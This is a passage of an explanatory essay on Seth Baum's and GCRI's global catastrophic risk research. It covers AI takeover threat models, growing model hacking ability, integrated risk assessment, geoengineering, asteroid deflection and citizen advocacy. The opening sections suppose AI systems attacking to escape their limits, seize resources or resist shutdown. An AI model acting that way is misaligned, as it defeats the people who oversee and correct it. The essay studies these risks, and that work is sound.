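Hacking has changed most since then. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of that name, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from 10% in early 2024. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026).

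Anthropic said that Mythos could disable software that banks, power plants and armed forces depend on. If so, hacking is no longer the clear shortfall it was in Baum's assessment. But greater skill closes only part of the gap he described, which was between a tool that people use and an AI that attacks on its own initiative to escape its limits or seize resources.

Completing set tasks is also easier than beating real defences. Baum defines strategizing as planning towards distant goals even against intelligent opponents, and a bank or an army has defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Success on apprentice-level tasks is weak evidence that a model could beat them. Anthropic's warning was about what Mythos could do if someone released it. Even a model that could break into a power plant's software would be far from able to defeat governments, armies and rival companies that were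 trying to shut it down.

An LLM's goals are harder to test than its skills. Baum warned in 2024 that an LLM's output is weak evidence of its goals, since a model may write about avoiding shutdown only because its training text contains similar passages.

But an AI may not need a hostile motive to cause a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control in which the AI only has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. Baum's seventh characteristic likewise includes goals that lead to disaster as a side effect. Greater hacking ability therefore matters even if gaining power is not one of the model's goals.

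Baum's low estimate was reasonable for GPT-4, but it can't be applied to the best current models without a new assessment. On his home page he still considers an imminent takeover unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty". The same page lists his July 2026 commentary on recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response to them. Models' improved hacking ability doesn't answer his question about intelligence amplification, which was whether existing LLMs do most of the leading research on new ones.

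### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Some critics think that Baum takes AI takeover too seriously. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a tool that people can keep under control and will change society gradually. One of its examples is a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in effect gave it the answer during testing, so it did worse in use. Failures like this are a reason to expect slow adoption, but they also show that testing can miss serious flaws, which is more worrying if the flaw is a dangerous goal.

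Others object that talk of takeover distracts from the harm AI already does. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argues for putting more urgent harms first. Baum agrees that low-paid labour, misinformation and biased text deserve attention, but doesn't think this is a reason to ignore takeover. Some also suspect that AI companies encourage fear to make their products seem powerful. Baum finds this plausible, though companies more often play down the risks of what they sell.

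Other experts see much greater danger than Baum does. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

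Baum's own scepticism rests largely on a view of how LLMs work. In *Parsing AI risk in early 2025*, an April 2025 commentary, he cited the "bags of heuristics" theory, which holds that a model relies on a large collection of narrow rules of thumb and has no general understanding of the world. If this is right, models may fail in unfamiliar situations, and a takeover would involve many of them. But his seven characteristics mostly concern what a model can do, regardless of how it works internally. If a large enough bag of heuristics can hack well, the theory offers little reassurance about hacking, which is one of the seven. His 2024 paper also cited a forecast that high-quality training text would run out by 2026, but models have kept improving.

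Polling won't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI models gave an average estimate of 10.2%, and that 221 of 241 usually named loss of control over AI as the main cause. This consensus may only reflect the similar text the models learned from. Human experts show no such agreement. Even on the much narrower question of whether AI would help someone create malware, experts in the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) differed widely. Baum doubts that anyone has real expertise on the probability of an LLM takeover, and advises researchers to consider whether a survey on it would be worth doing.

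### Baum's case for watching and preparing

In his 2018 article *Preventing an AI Apocalypse*, Baum argued that AI risk was high enough to justify a concerted policy response, according to Project Syndicate's *Seth Baum* page. In his 2024 paper, he recommends starting with modest measures, above all monitoring AI systems for growth in the seven characteristics. Clear warning signs could then trigger stronger steps, such as halting development until the danger is resolved. These steps would have to come early, because after a takeover it could be too late for any policy.

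By that standard, the growth in hacking ability since 2024 is a warning sign. But Baum set no threshold for how much change should trigger a halt and left governments to decide whether one characteristic is enough, which is a serious gap in a policy that depends on acting in time.

Baum was wary of the most drastic proposal, a worldwide moratorium that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted states to enforce, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre could start a nuclear war, which GCRI also works to prevent. Baum thought the LLMs of 2024 were too far from takeover to justify such measures. Newer models weaken this part of his argument, but an attack could still lead to nuclear war.

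Baum prefers measures that help with several problems at once. In a 2018 paper in *AI & Society*, he urged people concerned with near-term AI and people concerned with long-term AI to stop debating each other and look for policies that benefit both. His later work gives the example of strong oversight bodies in governments and companies, which could deal with biased or unreliable systems now and more dangerous ones later. This approach avoids the dispute over probabilities, but only for policies that are worth having anyway. It doesn't help people decide whether to stop a profitable project because of a takeover risk that half the experts dismiss.

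Baum now doubts that expert advice is enough. In July 2026 he wrote that he and his colleagues had mostly given politically neutral advice to officials, which left citizens out and built no public pressure to correct officials when they go wrong. He wants citizens to organise for better policy, with experts helping to inform their aims. He welcomes public opposition to data centres, which he says is shifting policy and hurting AI companies' business models. He also thinks activism can do harm, and gives the example of opposition to nuclear power, which he blames on mistaken ideas about the risks of different energy sources.

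## Weighing catastrophic risks together

GCRI's models of nuclear war and superintelligence each deal with one danger. But governments and donors must divide limited money among many dangers, and an action against one can make another worse. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) set out GCRI's integrated assessment, which would study all the dangers together. When Baum presented the project at Cambridge in 2017, with AI as his worked example, CSER described the project's aims as finding the total risk, its most worrying parts and the best ways to reduce it.

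### Why the biggest risk may not come first

Baum and Barrett ask what the risks are, how big they are, what actions could reduce them, and by how much. The most effective actions may not target the largest risks, because a large risk may be hard or expensive to reduce. Suppose war has a 10% chance of destroying civilization this century and a pandemic has a 1% chance. If $10 million of diplomacy would lower the risk from war to 9.9%, and $10 million of vaccine research would lower the risk from a pandemic to 0.5%, the vaccine research does five times as much good.

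To compare actions, they adapt a formula that Barrett published in 2017:

cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − P₁) × X / C,

where P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action, P₁ is the probability with it, C is the cost and X is the severity of a catastrophe. Severity is awkward to handle because the value of humanity's future could be astronomically large or even infinite. The formula gives every catastrophe the same X, which cancels out when an analyst compares two actions.

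Choosing projects on a limited budget is what mathematicians call a knapsack problem, in which a traveller wants the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. Suppose a donor has $10 million. Project A costs $6 million and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.30 percentage points. Projects B and C cost $5 million each and lower it by 0.24 points each. Project A reduces risk the most per dollar, but paying for it leaves too little money for either of the others. The donor should instead fund B and C, which together lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.48 points.

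Baum and Barrett accept that a single value of X hides important differences. After a catastrophe, humanity might die out, survive without ever rebuilding, or recover. Extinction or permanent collapse would mean losing most of the billion or so years that Earth should stay habitable. If humanity recovered, the loss might be far smaller, although the setback could also delay much larger achievements such as settling space. If only one nuclear war in five would end civilization for good, the formula overvalues preventing a war by up to a factor of five relative to preventing an extinction.

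The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that killing everyone would be vastly worse than killing 99% of people. Baum and Barrett object that he assumed a quick recovery, and that the losses could be comparable if the survivors never rebuilt. They also suggest that even one death might have effects that last into the distant future, so they do not find it obvious that a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction is worth more than saving one life for certain. Leaving this question open is a serious gap in a method for ranking actions against improbable catastrophes.

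### Actions that reduce several risks

Baum and Barrett sort the risks into four groups, partly because the same action often helps with several risks in a group.

| Group | Examples | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Climate change, biodiversity loss | Clean energy, fewer animal products |
| Technology disasters | AI, biotechnology, geoengineering | Safe designs, an international treaty on new technologies |
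| Large-scale violence | Nuclear war, biological war, bioterrorism | Arms control, better international relations |
| Natural disasters | Pandemics, asteroids, solar storms | Prevention where possible, resilience |

Resilience helps in every group of risks, though not against disasters that would kill everyone at the outset, such as some AI takeovers. Factories with spare capacity can keep supplying goods when a war or a pandemic cuts off trade, and food stockpiles help survivors when burning cities, an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption blocks sunlight. Baum makes a similar case for peace on his home page, arguing that better relations between rival countries could help with other catastrophic risks as well as war.

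An action that reduces two risks is worth taking whichever risk is larger, so analysts can recommend it without first estimating the size of each. They still need those estimates to decide whether a food stockpile is a better use of money than arms control.

### How much GCRI completed

Baum (2015) introduced the integrated assessment in a February article as GCRI's new flagship project. Three years later, he and Barrett still described their paper as a concept and "some initial work". The paper does not estimate the total risk or rank actions. The most developed parts, the separate models of nuclear war and superintelligence, lack many of the probabilities that the cost-effectiveness formula requires.

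Money and staff limited the project. In July 2016, Baum was mostly writing papers on AI with a grant for that subject, according to *Updates*, a news page on his website. In its plans for 2019, GCRI said that it aspired to work on all the risks but could work on only some. Its later work includes studies of how particular risks interact. An August 2026 report on militaries covers their effects on technology, the environment, outer space and disaster response as well as war.

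### When one catastrophe leads to another

GCRI's clearest example of interacting risks predates the integrated assessment. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, studied stratospheric geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within years, so the spraying has to continue. If it stops, temperatures rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without it, and farmers may not know which crops to plant.

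Any competent government would have a strong reason to keep spraying. Baum and colleagues worried that a nuclear war or pandemic could cause society to collapse, leaving nobody able to continue the spraying. Rapid warming would then hit people already struggling to survive.

Whether geoengineering is the safer choice therefore depends on risks that have nothing to do with the climate. Suppose that climate change alone has a 5% chance of ending civilization permanently, that geoengineering would remove this danger, and that there is a 10% chance of a war or pandemic that causes society to collapse. Survivors fail to rebuild 20% of the time in an ordinary climate, but 60% of the time if spraying stops and temperatures soar. The total risk of permanent collapse is then 6.9% without geoengineering and 6% with it. If the chance of such a war or pandemic is 15%, geoengineering becomes the riskier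 choice, with a total risk of 9% compared with about 7.9% without it.

In Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Baum concluded that researchers can answer such questions only by studying the risks together. A summary of the 2013 paper from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recommends geoengineering only if a global catastrophe from climate change alone is more likely than the double catastrophe. This rule assumes that society aims to minimise global catastrophic risk. Someone who cares more about heatwaves and floods in the next few decades might choose differently.

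The danger grows over time, because warming could last for centuries or millennia. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, cites a 0.1% to 1% annual risk of nuclear war and concludes that war would be virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. If the annual risk is constant, the chance of war reaches 95% after about 300 years at 1% and about 3,000 years at 0.1%. Other researchers have since argued that a sudden halt to geoengineering is much less likely than earlier work assumed.

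### The great downside dilemma

Baum uses the term "great downside dilemma" for a choice about whether to do something that could greatly improve human life but could also destroy civilization. American physicists faced one in 1945, when some of them feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, recommended more research, and went ahead. Baum says astronomers who send radio messages to possible alien civilizations face another, because nobody knows whether a reply would help or harm humanity.

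His main future examples are geoengineering and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable across many subjects. A safe AGI might prevent other catastrophes, so the decision to launch one depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose that civilization has a 10% chance of catastrophe without a certain technology. The technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, but otherwise it cuts the remaining risk to 5%. The total risk with it is

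0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

Using the technology is safer by a quarter of a percentage point. If its own risk is 5.5% instead of 5%, the total rises to about 10.2%, and abstaining becomes safer. Nobody can estimate such risks to within half a percentage point. Even GCRI's detailed estimate for inadvertent nuclear war had a range several points wide.

Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which most people would refuse but a poor and seriously ill person might accept. In the example, the acceptable risk from the technology likewise rises with the risk from other causes. If other causes carry a 10% risk, the technology is worth using only if its own risk is below about 5.3%. That limit rises to about 26% if the other risks total 30%, and falls to about 2% if they total 7%. Baum therefore suggests that people could reduce the risk from AGI by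 cutting emissions and poverty, because they would then have less reason to gamble on it.

Waiting may be better than either using the technology now or giving it up. If ten years of research would cut the technology's own risk from 5% to 3%, and those years carry about a 1% risk from other causes, the total is about 8.8%. In 2014, Baum thought there was still time for such research on both geoengineering and AGI, though he stressed that experts disagreed sharply about how soon AGI might arrive.

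The dilemma is harder if success would also make the future population much larger. Baum imagines an AGI with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without the AGI. If success would multiply the population by ten, the expected population would be the same even with a 90% chance of extinction. Baum asks whether humanity should take such bets but doesn't answer. Someone who wants only to minimise the chance of catastrophe would refuse them if the world were otherwise safe, but under the expected-value ethics that Baum and Barrett adopt, they could be worth taking.

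### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

Asteroid defence involves a similar conflict. A nuclear explosion could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but a programme to prepare for this might make nuclear war more likely. GCRI's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* summarises a 2019 study in which Baum tried to compare the two effects. Space agencies could deflect many asteroids by other means, so he counted only the extra protection nuclear explosives would give, mainly against the largest and most imminent threats.

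Even a slight increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh that benefit. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of a catastrophic asteroid that only a nuclear explosion could stop. If nuclear war has a 1% annual chance and would be equally severe, a programme that raised the chance of war to 1.0001% would cancel its whole benefit.

The effect could also go the other way. Keeping warheads for asteroids might obstruct disarmament, but experts disagree about whether nuclear weapons make the world more dangerous, by making major wars worse, or safer, by deterring them. Baum reached no definite conclusion, but he judged, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection programmes would tend to increase the total risk.

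Asteroids should be the easier risk to assess in this comparison. Baum and Barrett explain that astronomers can survey them and physicists can calculate the energy of an impact. In a 2016 study, Reinhardt and colleagues defined a cataclysmic collision as one that releases at least 200 megatons of energy. Earlier researchers had found that only asteroids at least a kilometre across could do this, but they found that a 300-metre asteroid could, and that most of the risk came from asteroids between those sizes. But nobody knows what a 200-megaton impact would do to civilization. Baum and Barrett regard the aftermath of catastrophes as the largest uncertainty in the field.

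### Can anyone put numbers on unprecedented events?

In 2013 Baum discussed global risks with GiveWell, which evaluates charities. According to notes that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, the astronomer Martin Rees's prediction that humanity had a 50% chance of surviving the next century was sensitive to many poorly understood details. An estimate of total risk has to include every risk, so the least certain ones can account for most of its uncertainty. More precise figures for asteroids hardly improve the estimate if the figure for AI could be wrong by tens of percentage points.

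Researchers still quote such numbers. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox examined ten ways of producing them. They found no single best method, since each has its own strengths and suits different purposes. Their main complaint was that people working on existential risk often repeat claims based on poor uses of a method when better ones exist. They pointed to conservation biologists, who have developed careful ways to question experts, and intelligence analysts, who have improved their forecasting.

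Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that the methods that give the best results are also the hardest to use, so better estimates will need large investments. He also argued that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe different events would be. Suppose nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year. If between 1% and 50% of such wars would cause permanent collapse, the existential risk from nuclear war is between 0.01% and 0.5% a year, a fiftyfold range that better data on false alarms would not narrow.

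Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that more rigorous methods are often harder to use, but said that researchers could easily improve both rigour and ease of use. Both views can be true, because someone who picks a number from memory could choose a better-founded one with little effort, whereas someone who has already built a detailed fault tree may need years of work to improve it.

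Baum also wants estimates to support decisions, which gives researchers a sensible way to choose what to study. In the geoengineering example, the best choice changes when the chance of a war or pandemic passes about 12%. A more precise estimate would be of little use if every credible estimate is below 5%, but more research could prevent a disastrous mistake if the estimates range from 5% to 20%.

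### What persuades people to act

Ranking actions correctly only helps if people act on the ranking. Researchers often argue for preventing catastrophes because one could deprive countless later generations of a good life. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) accepts that catastrophes can have such effects but observes that many people care only about the near future, or about themselves and their communities. He thinks much of the work of preventing catastrophe can go ahead without the far future argument.

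The most direct of the three approaches Baum and Barrett describe is to show decision-makers the analysis. This sometimes works. Mikhail Gorbachev said research on nuclear winter influenced his efforts to reduce the nuclear danger. It fails when people have different values or political and financial reasons to reject the findings. In a 2018 paper on scepticism about superintelligence, Baum warned that people could politicise the subject as they have climate change. In *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (2022), he and three co-authors argued that the young field of AI risk could learn from work on nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and asteroids.

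Another approach, called mainstreaming, connects a neglected risk to something people already worry about. Baum and Barrett suggest raising superintelligence in discussions of jobs lost to automation, because an AI able to do nearly any job might also be able to take control. The least direct approach relies on co-benefits, which are advantages unrelated to catastrophe. For example, someone may cycle only to get fit and still save energy.

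Climate policy has many co-benefits, far more than, say, research on how to contain a superintelligence. A campaign that depends on co-benefits may therefore put most of its effort into the risks for which it is easiest to win support. Baum and Barrett would handle this by asking officials, companies and citizens what they are able and willing to do. An action that needs a lot of persuasion would then have a higher cost in the knapsack problem, and an action that nobody can take would be left out.

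### From advising officials to organising citizens

Since 2025 Baum has looked more closely at how political systems make these choices. On his home page, he traces many of the problems in the United States to around the 1970s, when its political culture started becoming more individualistic, more tolerant of inequality and corruption, and less supportive of public solutions to social problems. Fewer people took part in civic life. He believes that this weakened democracy and made global catastrophic risk harder to address, and that the Trump administration has made both problems worse.

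His commentaries cover different parts of this argument. An April 2025 article is about the decline in public participation. That October, he examined how governments make decisions and criticised "abundance", a movement that blames burdensome procedures for shortages of things such as housing. In February 2026 he proposed "democratic welfarism" as a successor to neoliberalism, the market-oriented politics of recent decades. He published articles on corruption, the record of citizen advocacy and political organising between May and July.

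A January 2026 article directly relevant to the far future argument discusses research finding that many Americans think the present situation is already catastrophic, a belief Baum calls "statusquotastrophe". People who feel this way may care little about warnings of a worse disaster later. By the logic of Baum's Russian roulette example, they may also be more willing to gamble on a dangerous technology. Better living conditions could therefore reduce catastrophic risk, even if nobody votes for them with that aim.

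Baum's evidence that citizen pressure works comes largely from two campaigns. In the 1980s, Americans organised for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union, which he says helped to end the Cold War and may have prevented a nuclear war. In the 2010s, climate campaigners fell short when they relied on insiders and succeeded after they involved the grassroots. Neither case isolates the effect of public pressure. In the first, Gorbachev gave some of the credit to scientists whose findings reached a head of government. Baum now considers that kind of expert influence insufficient.
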